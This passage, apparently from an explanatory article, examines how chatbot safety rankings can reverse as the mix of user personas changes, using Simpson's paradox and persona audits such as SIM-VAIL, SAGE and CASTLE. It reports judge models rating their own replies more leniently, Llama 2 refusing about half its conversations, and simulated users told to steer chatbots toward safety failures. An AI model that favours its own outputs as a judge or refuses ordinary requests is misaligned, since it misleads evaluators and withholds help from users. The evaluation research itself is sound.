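A tiny reversal may not matter. Movahhedrad and colleagues therefore define their "reversal distance" as the total variation distance to the nearest mix where the leader is behind by a chosen margin. Starting from the 95/4/1 mix, 8.5 percent of users have to move for A to fall a full point behind B. Any error in the measured gaps also affects these distances. For one pair of uncertainty scores, they got a distance of about 13 percent from one half of their data and about 17 percent from the other.

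Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, measure distance by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which depends on how much each share changes in proportion to its starting size. Their s-value runs from 0 for a stable result to 1 for one that the slightest shift can overturn, and they suggest treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability. A's lead at 95/4/1 has an s-value of 0.96 and B's lead at equal shares has 0.82. Both would therefore count as unstable, even though B's lead survives replacing almost three quarters of the population. They also say that the threshold should depend on the shifts one expects.

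The s-value also doesn't cover shifts that introduce a persona whose starting share is zero. If the evaluator assumed no deluded users, A's lead would have an s-value of 0, which indicates perfect stability, but adding about 5 percent deluded users would reverse it. Contamination and total variation both cover such shifts, as long as the evaluator has tested the persona.

### When a rare persona decides the order

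The gap between A and B is twenty times as large for deluded users as for general users, so one deluded user affects the comparison as much as twenty general users. A persona can therefore decide the order even if it is a small share of the population. If its share is w and its gap is $|d|$, it can overturn an average lead of up to $w|d|/(1-w)$ among all other users.

| Share of the rare persona | Largest lead it overturns with a 20-point gap | Largest lead it overturns with a 100-point gap |
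|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 1% | 0.20 points | 1.01 points |
| 0.1% | 0.02 points | 0.10 points |

In the 95/4/1 mix, A leads by an average of 1.04 points among general and distressed users. Deluded users make up 1 percent of that mix and can overturn a lead of only 0.20 points, so A stays ahead. At 5 percent, they can overturn a lead of 1.05 points, which is slightly more than 1.04.

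Since harm rates can't differ by more than 100 points, the last column is a hard limit when every conversation counts equally. If one model is more than about a point safer on average with everyone else, a persona with a 1 percent share can't change the order, however high that model's harm rate is for that persona. An evaluator can use this to decide which rare personas are worth testing. Severity weights raise the limit in proportion, so a persona with a 0.1 percent share can still decide the order if people judge harm to those users to be a hundred times as bad.

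## Is such a reversal an instance of Simpson's paradox?

Such a reversal is not an instance of Simpson's paradox. A and B swap ranks because each is safer with some personas, and a change in their shared mix of users shifts weight from one group of personas to the other. In Simpson's paradox, one model is safer with every persona but still has the higher harm rate in the pooled data. This can only happen if the two models have different mixes of users.

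In the invented example, model A is safer than model C with all three personas. Suppose that A's users are 80 percent general, 10 percent distressed and 10 percent deluded, while C's are 95 percent general, 4 percent distressed and 1 percent deluded. Someone who looks only at the overall share of harmful conversations will find 5.4 percent for A and 3.7 percent for C, and conclude that C is safer. The table gives each model's aggregate harm rate with each set of users.

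| Users | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| A's own users (80/10/10) | 5.40% | 7.90% |
| C's own users (95/4/1) | 1.59% | 3.70% |

A has the lower rate in both rows. The pooled comparison uses A's rate from the top row and C's from the bottom row, so A looks worse only because more of its users are deluded.

With one shared mix this is impossible, because A dominates C. A reversal under a shared mix requires a crossing.

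If the two models' user mixes can differ without limit, guaranteeing the order requires a much stricter condition than dominance. A's highest persona rate must be below C's lowest, so that A has the lower pooled rate whoever uses either model. Otherwise, some pair of mixes can reverse the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) derives this condition from the fact that a pooled rate always lies between the lowest and highest group rates. A and C are far from meeting it because their ranges overlap almost completely, and most pairs of chatbots probably are too.

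In random data, Simpson's paradox is much rarer than a crossing. The encyclopedia cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman that put the paradox's probability at no more than about 3 percent. With two groups and independent group rates, half of all pairs of models cross. But people don't choose chatbots at random, so the 3 percent figure is a weak guide to how often the paradox affects real usage data.

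### From a pack of cards to Berkeley

Karl Pearson described the effect in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903, but it is named after Edward Simpson. In *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, Simpson (1951) imagined an investigator who wants to know whether court cards (kings, queens and knaves) are as common among red cards as among black ones. A baby has played with the pack and dirtied some of the cards. Among the dirty cards, 8 of the 12 red ones and 5 of the 8 black ones are plain (not court cards), as are 12 of the 14 red ones and 15 of the 18 black ones among the clean cards. The proportion of plain cards is therefore higher for red than for black in both groups, yet in the whole pack 20 of the 26 cards of each colour are plain. Simpson thought the comparison across the whole pack was the sensible one.

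He then gave the same numbers a medical meaning. A treatment raises survival among men from 4 in 7 to 8 in 13, and among women from 2 in 5 to 12 in 27, but overall half of the treated and half of the untreated patients survive. The benefit disappears in the totals because women survive less often and make up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones. This time Simpson thought the separate tables were the better guide, since one could hardly reject a treatment that helps both men and women. Whether to pool therefore depends on what the groups are and how they arose, not just on the numbers.

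In Simpson's example, the association disappears but doesn't reverse. Cohen and Nagel had already set a full reversal as an exercise for logic students in 1934. Pearl (2016) recounts in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that the mathematician Colin Blyth later coined the name "Simpson's paradox". Blyth defined it as a case where an outcome is less likely overall with some factor than without it, but at least as likely with the factor both when a further condition holds and when it doesn't.

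The best-known real case is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell showed in 1975 that women applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants. Together, the six largest departments admitted 45 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women, although women had the higher rate in four of the six. About half of the men applied to the two departments with the highest admission rates, compared with 7 percent of the women. If the men and the women had each divided their applications among the six departments in the same proportions as all applicants combined, about 39 percent of the men and 43 percent of the women would have got in.

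Berkeley isn't a pure example, because the data contain a crossing as well as a difference in mix. Men had the higher admission rate in the other two departments, so if most applicants of both sexes had chosen those two, men would have had the higher overall rate even with identical application patterns. Early Covid-19 figures are a purer example. Italy had a higher fatality rate than China overall, but China had the higher rate in every age group.

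### Why models end up with different users

Persona tests usually avoid the problem by giving every model the same number of conversations with each persona. Usage logs lack this balance because users choose their model. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how users react when a chatbot refuses a request, used logs from a public demo where visitors picked a model from a list. In those logs, 5.7 percent of conversations with Claude-1 and 34.2 percent of those with Vicuna-33b opened with a message that OpenAI's moderation tool scored above 0.01 for risk, a low threshold, though most harmless messages fall below it.

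A difference of that size could easily distort a ranking. Suppose two identical models each cause harm in 5 percent of conversations that open with a risky message and in 0.5 percent of the rest. If the first model received Claude-1's share of risky messages, its pooled rate would be 0.76 percent. If the second received Vicuna-33b's share, its pooled rate would be 2.04 percent, and it would look almost three times as harmful as the first.

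Kireyev also measured the same model on two pools of users. Because a model's replies vary randomly, the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers it. He used this variation to compare conversations with very similar opening messages and estimate how much a refusal reduces the chance that the user writes again. For one fixed version of GPT-4o, a refusal reduced that chance by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky messages. Both pools came from the same website and overlapped in time, and both estimates cover only messages above the risk threshold.

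This study measures whether users keep talking, not whether they come to harm. The 95 percent confidence intervals also overlap slightly (2.7 to 12.6 points and 1.5 to 4.4), so some of the difference may be chance. Still, comparing GPT-4o's figure from one pool with another model's figure from the other would be a mistake, and Kireyev warns against ranking models across pools.

Using the same pool for both models wouldn't necessarily settle their order either. GPT-4o-mini's estimated reduction was 1.0 point in general traffic and 4.9 points in the risky sample. If these estimates are right, GPT-4o lost more users to refusals than GPT-4o-mini did in the first pool and fewer in the second. That would be a crossing, not Simpson's paradox, because each comparison uses the same pool for both models. But neither GPT-4o-mini figure is distinguishable from zero, so the evidence for a crossing is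 weak.

Even in a balanced test, the mix can differ between models if some conversations end early, as they can in Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit. Suppose A and C each have ten conversations of 20 turns with every persona, and the percentages in the invented example are now shares of harmful turns. Pooling all the turns gives 15.7 percent for A and 19.3 percent for C. If C's conversations with deluded users stop after five turns, those users supply only a ninth of C's turns instead of a third, and C's pooled rate falls to 10.8 percent. C then appears safer than A, even though it is worse with every persona. Averaging within each persona first and then across personas avoids this, provided the turns before the stop are typical of those that would have followed.

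Dropping failed conversations can have the same effect, because the riskiest ones may fail more often. When Kireyev used an OpenAI model to label refusals, the company's content filter rejected some of the requests. He had a second, open-weight model label those conversations instead of discarding them.

### Simulated users who drift apart

Equal numbers of complete conversations may still not be enough, because two simulated users with the same profile can turn into different people. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a language model uses the whole conversation to fill in whatever its instructions leave out. A simulated "30-year-old man" may become a serious athlete if his health coach talks in technical terms, or someone who rarely exercises if the coach keeps things general. If the second man is happier with his coach, the reason could be either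 the coach or the man.

Lin and colleagues tested this with six models as simulated users. For five of them, they ran 30 trials under each of two conditions for each of 100 personas, described only by age and sex. For Gemini 3 Flash, they used 10 personas and five trials because of the computing cost. In one experiment, the simulated user read a statement for or against making border security a priority and then answered a survey question about it. In two others, the user talked with an assistant that either praised or criticised a particular book or film.

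To detect drift, Lin and colleagues then asked about traits that the conversation couldn't have changed in a real person, such as race and citizenship, along with political party and ideology. They compared the answers under the two conditions using total variation distance, the same measure used to compare two user mixes. They found substantial differences for most models, although the two smallest and oldest showed very little drift in the film experiment. They suggest that more capable models may drift more because they are better at inferring a coherent person from the context.

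Some of the measured distance is noise, as they acknowledge. If a yes-or-no trait is evenly split and doesn't drift, 30 trials per condition will still give an average distance of about 10 percentage points, and five trials will give about 25. So the raw distances overstate the drift, especially for Gemini.

Adding detail to the profiles often reduced the drift, but the kind of detail mattered. Lin and colleagues asked the simulated users further questions, added some of the answers to the profiles and repeated the experiment. In the survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status sometimes made the drift worse. Answers closely related to the topic generally reduced it, though GPT-OSS-20B hardly improved in the conversations about books and films. The estimated effects of the statements and assistants also changed over the first few rounds before settling, which suggests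 that drift had been distorting them. A more detailed profile may also make the answers less varied, which would reduce the noise in the distance even if the drift stayed the same.

None of these experiments measured chatbot safety, so it is unknown how much drift affects safety rankings. The mechanism would still apply, because each model gives the simulated user a different conversation to react to. If a "distressed user" becomes more desperate with one model than with another, the two models' harm rates for that persona describe different kinds of users. Changing the weights on the personas can't correct this, because the difference is within a single persona.

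### Putting every model on one mix

When the persona columns are comparable, the remedy for Simpson's paradox is direct standardisation, calculating every model's aggregate harm rate with the same user mix. Either row of the table does this for A and C. A leads by 2.11 points with C's user mix and by 2.50 with its own, so the choice of mix changes the size of the lead but not which model is ahead.

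In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used this method to check a comparison between parts of the web. They estimated that 11.6 percent of pages on the most central websites contained AI-generated text, compared with 27.5 percent on the least central. The two groups also differed in language, page length and type of domain (such as .com or .gov), any of which might have explained the gap. Standardising all six groups of websites in the study to the same composition changed the estimates to 11.1 and 26.7 percent. The largest change, from 13.2 to 14.3 percent, was in a group with relatively few pages on .com, the type of domain with the most AI text. The order of the groups stayed the same, so these differences in composition couldn't explain the order.

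Standardising two models to the same user mix removes the difference in mix, but if the models cross, their order still depends on which mix the evaluator chooses. If A's users are split 95/4/1 and B's 80/10/10, the pooled rates are 1.59 percent for A and 4.40 percent for B. Giving both models A's users leaves A ahead by 0.83 points, while giving both B's users puts B ahead by 1.00 point.

### How much of a gap comes from the mix?

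An evaluator may also want to explain a gap that has already appeared in pooled data. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to do this in 1955. It splits the gap into a part due to different harm rates and a part due to different mixes:

$$H_A(w^A) - H_C(w^C) = \sum_k \frac{w_k^A + w_k^C}{2}\,(h_{Ak} - h_{Ck}) + \sum_k \frac{h_{Ak} + h_{Ck}}{2}\,(w_k^A - w_k^C)$$

The first sum, the rate part, compares the models' harm rates using the average of their two mixes. The second, the mix part, compares the mixes using the average of the two models' harm rates. The calculation for A and C follows.

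| Persona | Average share | A's rate minus C's | Rate part | Average rate | A's share minus C's | Mix part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 87.5% | −2 | −1.75 | 2% | −15 | −0.30 |
| Distressed | 7% | −4 | −0.28 | 8% | +6 | +0.48 |
| Deluded | 5.5% | −5 | −0.28 | 42.5% | +9 | +3.83 |
| Total | | | −2.31 | | | +4.01 |

All figures except the average shares and average rates are in percentage points. A's lower harm rates reduce its pooled rate by 2.31 points relative to C's, but its mix of users raises it by 4.01 points, so A's pooled rate is 1.70 points worse. Nearly all of the 4.01 points come from A's larger share of deluded users.

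Lin and colleagues arrive at the same algebra for drifting personas. The observed difference equals the true effect of a treatment plus a selection term for the change in who the simulated users are. They can't calculate the two parts directly because they don't observe all the traits that drift.

The rate part can be close to zero even when there is a crossing. For A with 95/4/1 users and B with 80/10/10 users, it is only +0.09 points, because A's 0.83-point lead with one set of users and B's 1.00-point lead with the other nearly cancel when averaged. An evaluator should therefore check the individual rate differences before concluding that two models are about equally safe.

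### When a common mix gives the wrong answer

All of this assumes that the model doesn't affect which group a user belongs to. Pearl makes the assumption explicit in his causal version of the "sure-thing principle". An action that makes an outcome more likely in every subpopulation must make it more likely overall, provided that the action doesn't change the sizes of the subpopulations.

A chatbot could easily break this condition. Suppose that two more invented models, E and F, both start with general users only. After some months, 10 percent of E's users have developed delusional beliefs, compared with 1 percent of F's. E's harm rates are 1 percent with general users and 20 percent with deluded ones, and F's are 2 and 25 percent. E has the lower rate in both groups, so it would look safer under any common mix. But its pooled rate is higher, at 2.9 percent compared with F's 2.2 percent.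 The pooled figures are the right ones here because E's behaviour caused it to have more deluded users. Standardising would remove that harm from the comparison.

A model can also change how an evaluator classifies its users. Pearl discusses an old joke, often attributed to Will Rogers, that people who moved from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. Similarly, when better detection moves mildly ill people from the "healthy" group to the "ill" group, life expectancy rises in both groups, although nobody lives longer.

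Suppose a chatbot has 900 users recorded as general, of whom nine are harmed, and 100 recorded as distressed, of whom 20 are harmed. A second chatbot causes exactly the same harm but asks users how they feel, so 50 users who would have been recorded as general are recorded as distressed, including four of the nine who are harmed. The harm rate falls from 1.0 to 0.6 percent for general users and from 20 to 16 percent for distressed users. The second chatbot now dominates the first, although 29 of 1,000 users are harmed with either one.

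To avoid both errors, evaluators should classify users by what was true before the conversation began. This is easier in a persona test than in usage logs, because the testers write the profile in advance. The same rule limits what testers should correct for when simulated users drift. If a user's race changes, the simulation has made an error, but a change in mood may be an effect of the chatbot. Lin and colleagues' extra profile questions for the book and film experiments include one about the user's general mood that day, which the simulated user answers after the conversation. In a safety test, adding that answer to the profile could make harm done by one chatbot a starting condition for both.

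## What do persona-based safety evaluations show about the order of models?

Weilnhammer and colleagues designed an audit, SIM-VAIL, to test whether a chatbot's risk depends on who is using it. The results also give some idea of how much the order of chatbots depends on the user. They wrote 30 personas by combining five psychological vulnerabilities with six things a user might want. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment. The user might want a belief confirmed, permission for something risky, reassurance, or emotional support to lean on, or might want to play down symptoms or romanticise them. Each of nine chatbots talked to each persona three times, for a total of 810 conversations, or 90 per chatbot.

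Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, even when it was also the chatbot under test. It was given a description of the persona and told to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure without openly asking for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. Each conversation ran for at most ten turns. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored the conversation for "concerning behaviour" from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful), so the evaluation reports average severity instead of a harm rate.

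Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.02. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, though Grok 4 did worse than Grok 3.

Finding every crossing requires each chatbot's average for each vulnerability. Weilnhammer and colleagues plot these averages but don't print the numbers. They have published the conversations and scores, and a reviewer in the journal's *Peer Review File* reports that the repository includes all the data needed for the analysis, so anyone could compile the full list. The printed figures are enough to draw some conclusions about which chatbot ranks first.

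The scores appear to be whole numbers, as the same reviewer noted. If so, an average of 1.02 over 90 conversations means that Sonnet 4.5's scores total only two points above the minimum, and at least 88 of its conversations scored 1. Even if both points came from the same vulnerability, its average there would be 1.11. Since no rival can score below 1, none can beat Sonnet by more than 0.11 points on any vulnerability. GPT-5 is 2.00 points behind overall. By the replacement formula L/(L + M), users with that one vulnerability would have to replace about 95 percent of an equal mix for GPT-5 to overtake Sonnet. Counting the 30 personas separately raises a rival's largest possible advantage to 0.67 points and lowers the required share to 75 percent. Sonnet therefore comes close to dominance, though these scores don't prove it.

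This near-guarantee applies only to the original audit. Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the test of Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge, and Sonnet's average rose to 1.9. They note that this is still the lowest score, but they compare it with GPT-5's 3.02 from the first audit, which used a different simulated user and judge. An average of 1.9 also leaves much more room for a bad result with one group of users. Sonnet could average 5.5 with users who have one vulnerability if it scored 1 with each of the other four groups.

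The choice of judge could matter for closer models too. When four of the tested models each judged a shared set of conversations, they scored their own replies 0.9 points lower on average than the other judges did. The main ranking avoids this problem because its judge, Opus 4.5, wasn't one of the nine chatbots. GPT-5.2 also rescored all 810 conversations, and its overall risk scores had a 0.91 correlation with Opus's. With a correlation that high, a large reordering is unlikely, but models next to each other in the ranking could still swap places.

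The 30 personas also leave out psychologically healthy users. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested this group separately in a smaller run of 18 conversations per chatbot and found significantly lower scores. Most users of a general chatbot probably resemble this group more than any of the 30 personas, so a ranking for a real product would depend heavily on this group's scores.

### When the gaps change but the order holds

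The gap in risk between the Grok models and other chatbots can vary greatly with the type of user. Weilnhammer and colleagues used 13 risk scores to place conversations on a two-dimensional map, whose main axis has a 0.97 correlation with concerning behaviour. Grok 3 and Grok 4 are close to the other chatbots on this map when users have OCD, but when users are manic, they are far into the high-risk region while the others stay much lower.

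Statisticians call this an interaction. Without one, each score would be the sum of a number for the chatbot and a number for the vulnerability, so the gap between two chatbots would be the same for every vulnerability. An F-test compares the departures from this pattern with the variation among repeated conversations, and gives a value near 1 if the departures are only noise. For vulnerability and chatbot, the result was F(32, 540) = 4.65 (p < 0.001). The gaps therefore vary, but the test doesn't show whether any two chatbots switch order. The Grok pattern would produce a strong interaction even if Grok were the riskiest choice for both OCD and manic users.

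In Liao and colleagues' figures for five or more flags, the gap between Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 grows from 41.7 points with users who had suicidal thoughts to 90.0 points with users who had a plan. GPT-5.5 is safer with both groups, so no mix of the two can reverse the order.

Some of the interaction in SIM-VAIL may come from the scale. Scores were lowest overall with OCD users, and no score can go below 1, so the chatbots may look similar with those users because there is little room for a gap. Stretching the bottom of the scale would widen such gaps and could make the interaction disappear, but it could not remove a crossing, where two chatbots swap order between user types.

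The published test results also give a rough idea of how large the shifts are. Because every chatbot had the same number of conversations with every persona, multiplying F − 1 by the first number in brackets (the degrees of freedom) estimates how much each source contributes to the differences between chatbots, beyond noise.

| Source of differences between chatbots | F | Degrees of freedom | (F − 1) × degrees of freedom | Share |
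|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant across personas | 102.4 | 8 | 811 | 75% |
| Depends on the vulnerability | 4.65 | 32 | 117 | 11% |
| Depends on what the user wants | 2.31 | 40 | 52 | 5% |
| Depends on the combination | 1.60 | 160 | 96 | 9% |

Three quarters of the differences between chatbots are the same whoever the user is. After a correction for the limited number of personas, this implies that the gaps between chatbots correlate at about 0.84 between vulnerabilities and about 0.75 between individual personas. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, one chatbot should dominate the other across all five vulnerabilities in roughly 63 percent of pairs, or about 23 of the 36 pairs that nine chatbots form. Across all 30 personas, this should happen in only about 25 percent of pairs, or about nine.

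These are estimates from summary statistics, and a count from the open data would be better. The chatbots' scores don't fit a normal distribution perfectly, since Sonnet 4.5's are close to the bottom of the scale. Although the correlation is well above the 0.5 that gave a 6.5 percent chance of dominance with 30 personas, most pairs of models would probably still reverse order for at least one persona.

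Weilnhammer and colleagues describe Sonnet 4.5, both Grok models and Llama 3.1 70B as fairly consistent across personas. They found that GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the two Gemini 2.5 models depended more on context, so changes in order seem most likely among those five. They warn that "leaderboard-style comparisons can be misleading unless they specify where a model fails". They also suggest that a system could use different models for replies at different points in a conversation. Choosing a model by type of user would reduce risk only if the order of models changes between types, since otherwise the same model would always be the best choice.

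### The same advice for different users

*Safe for Whom?* provides the clearest case of a stable order. Kempermann and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for advice on health and money, using questions that anybody might ask. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 then scored the overall safety of each answer for each client, from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe).

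| Model | Health, low vulnerability | Health, medium | Health, high | Finance, low vulnerability | Finance, medium | Finance, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |

Higher scores are safer. In all six columns, GPT-5 scores highest, Gemini second and Claude third. Going by these averages, no mix of topics and vulnerability levels would change the ranking.

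The user mix has a large effect on the scores themselves. Each model scores 2.3 to 2.6 points lower for highly vulnerable users than for users with low vulnerability, while the gap between the best and worst models is never more than 0.5 points. A company serving only well-supported users could therefore report a much better score with Claude, the lowest-ranked model, than a company serving vulnerable users could with GPT-5.

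The agreement between columns is weaker evidence of a stable order than it seems, because the models never saw the client profiles. The judge reread the same answers for each client, so no model had the chance to handle a vulnerable user especially well or badly. An answer with sensible warnings probably suits most clients better than one without them. Some of the gaps are also only 0.1 points and could be close to zero before rounding.

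In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to the question. The answers became somewhat safer for highly vulnerable users, whose scores rose from about 3 to almost 4. A model's score in this experiment also depends on how well it uses those facts, so models seem more likely to change order as the mix of users changes than in the first experiment.

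### Which users are hard, and which models are safe

An evaluation can report a lot about personas without showing whether the models rank in the same order for each one. Using their SAGE framework, Jindal and colleagues ran 900 opening messages against each of seven models, producing 6,300 conversations. The models were Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-4o, and two sizes each of Llama 2 and Phi-3. Mistral 7B also played the users, and GPT-4o was also the judge.

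Jindal and colleagues pooled all seven models to compare personality traits. Users high in extraversion drew harm in 7.51 percent of conversations, compared with 5.85 percent for users low in it. High conscientiousness raised the rate by about 1.5 percentage points and high openness by about 1.4, while neuroticism made almost no difference. Highly extraverted users who were low in the other four traits had the lowest rate. Jindal and colleagues think these users were so blunt about harmful topics that the models could easily detect their intent.

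These figures show which users are harder to handle safely on average, but not which model is safest with each type of user. Even if every model did worst with the same users, one model could be safer with some users and another safer with others. In the invented example, A, B and C all do best with general users and worst with deluded users, yet whether A or B ranks higher depends on the mix. Jindal and colleagues similarly found that sexual content had the highest harm rate for every model, but this compares categories of harm and doesn't show how the models rank.

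Anyone could use the published data to calculate a harm rate for each model with each personality. But each model had 900 conversations across 32 personalities, or about 28 per personality. At the average harm rate, about two of those 28 would be harmful, so a difference of one or two conversations could determine the order of the models for any personality.

The published breakdown by conversation length is better for comparing models. Length isn't a persona, but it also differs between groups of users, so the same algebra applies. Jindal and colleagues capped conversations at five, six or seven turns.

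| Model or family | Harm rate, up to 5 turns | Up to 6 turns | Up to 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2.4% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 5.5% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| Mistral | 8.2% | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| Phi-3 | 6.6% | 7.4% | 11.5% |

Llama 2 is the safest and GPT-4o the second safest at every turn limit. Phi-3 is safer than Mistral with a limit of five or six turns but less safe with seven. If some conversations had a five-turn limit and the rest a seven-turn limit, Mistral would be safer than Phi-3 overall once more than 44 percent had the seven-turn limit. Each model family has about 600 conversations at each limit, so the two-point gap at seven turns amounts to about twelve conversations and may well be noise.

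At least part of Llama 2's lead comes from refusals. It declined to engage in about half of the conversations with up to five or six turns and in 58.8 percent of the longest ones. Jindal and colleagues also calculate an index that multiplies the share of conversations without harm by the share without a refusal. GPT-4o scores highest on this index, at 78 percent, and the two Llama 2 models score lowest, at 49 and 44 percent. A buyer who cares about usefulness as well as safety would rank the models very differently, whatever the user mix.

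### Students and languages

*CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 92,908 questions in Chinese and English from simulated students aged 7 to 22. Each question belongs to one of 15 topics, such as academic pressure, cheating or emotional dependence on a virtual companion. Each is based on a student profile with 14 attributes, including age, personality, mood and recent success or failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how well the model noticed risks, recognised the student's feelings and suited its answer to the student. The average of these three ratings gives each answer a score from 1 to 5, where higher is safer.

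In the main comparison, the models saw only the question, not the student's profile, and every model's overall average was below 2.5. Jia and colleagues break down these results by topic and language, but not by student type. Topics partly overlap with student types because the rules for generating profiles exclude some combinations. For instance, students with questions about emotional health can't be low in neuroticism, and students whose thinking has become rigid can't believe that ability grows with effort.

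The clearest changes of order are between languages, as these six models show.

| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.42 | 2.02 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.20 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.16 | 1.76 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 1.97 | 1.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.93 | 1.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.71 | 1.72 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and QwQ-32B keep their places, but the next two models swap, and so do the last two. Gemini is safer than ERNIE unless more than 63 percent of the questions are in English. Mistral-7B has the lowest Chinese score of all 18 models, but in English it beats Qwen2.5-7B and two other small models. Overall, it overtakes Qwen2.5-7B once about 59 percent of the questions are in English.

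Jia and colleagues tested 16 general-purpose models and two designed for education. Of the 120 pairs of general-purpose models, 102 (85 percent) keep the same order in Chinese and English or tie in one of the languages, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two orders were unrelated. The other 18 pairs reverse order. Six of these include ERNIE, which does relatively well in English, and none include Claude Haiku 4.5. Differences in the questions could explain some of the reversals, since the English questions aren't translations of the Chinese ones.

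In English, Claude Haiku 4.5 leads Qwen3-235B by 0.09 points overall, but Qwen3-235B leads on one group of topics. It scores 1.91 to Haiku's 1.88 on questions about becoming dependent on AI for learning. Replacing about three quarters of the English questions with questions from this group would bring the two models level, though the gaps are so small that rounding alone could change that fraction a lot.

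A bigger problem is that Haiku judged its own answers, and it was also one of the four models that generated the data. Jia and colleagues chose it as judge because its scores agreed best with those of ten human experts, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but a judge can agree well with experts overall and still favour itself. Weilnhammer and colleagues measured a self-preference of 0.9 points on a scale with a range of nine. The same relative bias would be 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Haiku leads the second-best model by only 0.21 points in Chinese and 0.09 in English, so a bias of that size could explain its first place.

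Jia and colleagues also gave models the full student profile, which raised QwQ-32B's score by 2.06 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 1.14. QwQ was already ahead without the profile (2.20 against 1.95 in Chinese), so the profile widened its lead. Again, the effect differed greatly between models but did not change their order, though here the difference in conditions was what the models were told about the user.

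### Personas that contain other personas

Averaging several personas into one column can hide the fact that different models are safer for different personas. Suppose two models talk to two kinds of depressed user, and higher severity scores are worse. The first model scores 2 with the first kind and 6 with the second, while the second model scores 5 with both. In a single column for depression, the first model is safer, with an average of 4 against 5. But the second model is safer with the second kind of user, and would be safer overall if that kind made up more than three quarters of depressed users.

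This limits what we can conclude from the stable order in *Safe for Whom?* Each column of that table averages twelve client profiles, three for each of four themes, and the ranking could differ for some of them. In SIM-VAIL, OCD users were generally low-risk, but their risk was higher when they wanted to depend on the chatbot or plan something risky. A model ranking that holds for OCD users on average might not hold for those who want help with a risky plan.

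One written profile can fit many different people. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that represents a user as a network of events, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and physical sensations that affect one another. For example, anxiety may stop a patient from talking about their problems, which makes them more isolated and then more anxious. The simulator hides some of these links at first, but the conversation can reveal them. The networks are based on 516 psychotherapy cases.

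The simulator ran each of 45 short profiles four times, and the runs were compared on 141 attributes of the user's behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the runs scored 0.973 for variety and 0.941 for agreement with the original profile. Two older simulators agreed with the profile more closely (0.994 and 0.972) but varied considerably less. Adding fixed details to the profile made the runs more alike.

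The harm rate for a briefly described persona is therefore also an average, weighted by how often the simulator produces each version of that persona. Two models could rank in one order with a simulator that plays nearly the same depressed patient every time and in the opposite order with a more varied simulator, even if the written personas and their shares stay the same. Li and colleagues also found safety failures in long conversations between AI systems and vulnerable users, so how a user changes during a conversation may matter for safety. The realism of simulated users is a separate problem.

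### Which positions seem stable?

In these evaluations, first place is more stable than last place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stays first under almost any mix of users in the main SIM-VAIL audit, GPT-5 leads every column in *Safe for Whom?*, and Llama 2 leads at every conversation length in SAGE. Claude Haiku 4.5 loses first place in *CASTLE* only on one group of English topics. But last place changes with conversation length in SAGE and with language in *CASTLE*.

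How reliably a leader stays first probably depends on how far ahead it is. Sonnet 4.5 led the next chatbot by two points, and Llama 2 had refused about half of its conversations. On the Human Development Index, the top countries were so close together that most pairs switched order. Buyers comparing several good models with similar averages should expect rankings more like those of the index.

The evidence about middle ranks is weaker. *CASTLE* shows clear swaps there, but between languages rather than personas. The SIM-VAIL estimate suggests many crossings but doesn't identify them. It is too early to say how often a change in the mix of personas reorders the middle of a ranking.

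The companies have since released successors to all the commercial models in these evaluations. The results can still help show how common crossings are, but they are a poor guide to which product is safest now. A new version may also rank differently from its predecessor, as the two Groks did.

Of the four evaluations that compare models, only *Safe for Whom?* reports a score for each model with each type of user in its main results, but the models in that comparison received no information about who the user was. Others could calculate such scores from the public SIM-VAIL and SAGE data, in which the models did respond to the user, although SAGE has few conversations for each personality.

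## Which user mixes should a ranking be tested against?

If two models swap ranks as the user mix changes, an evaluator has to decide which mixes are plausible. A reversal that happens only when every user has delusional beliefs is no reason to distrust a ranking, but one that happens when 5 percent of users have them might be, depending on the product. The plausible set contains every mix that the evidence doesn't rule out, and a ranking is fragile if any mix in that set reverses it.

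### Published figures on real users

The best-known estimates of how many chatbot users are in serious trouble come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
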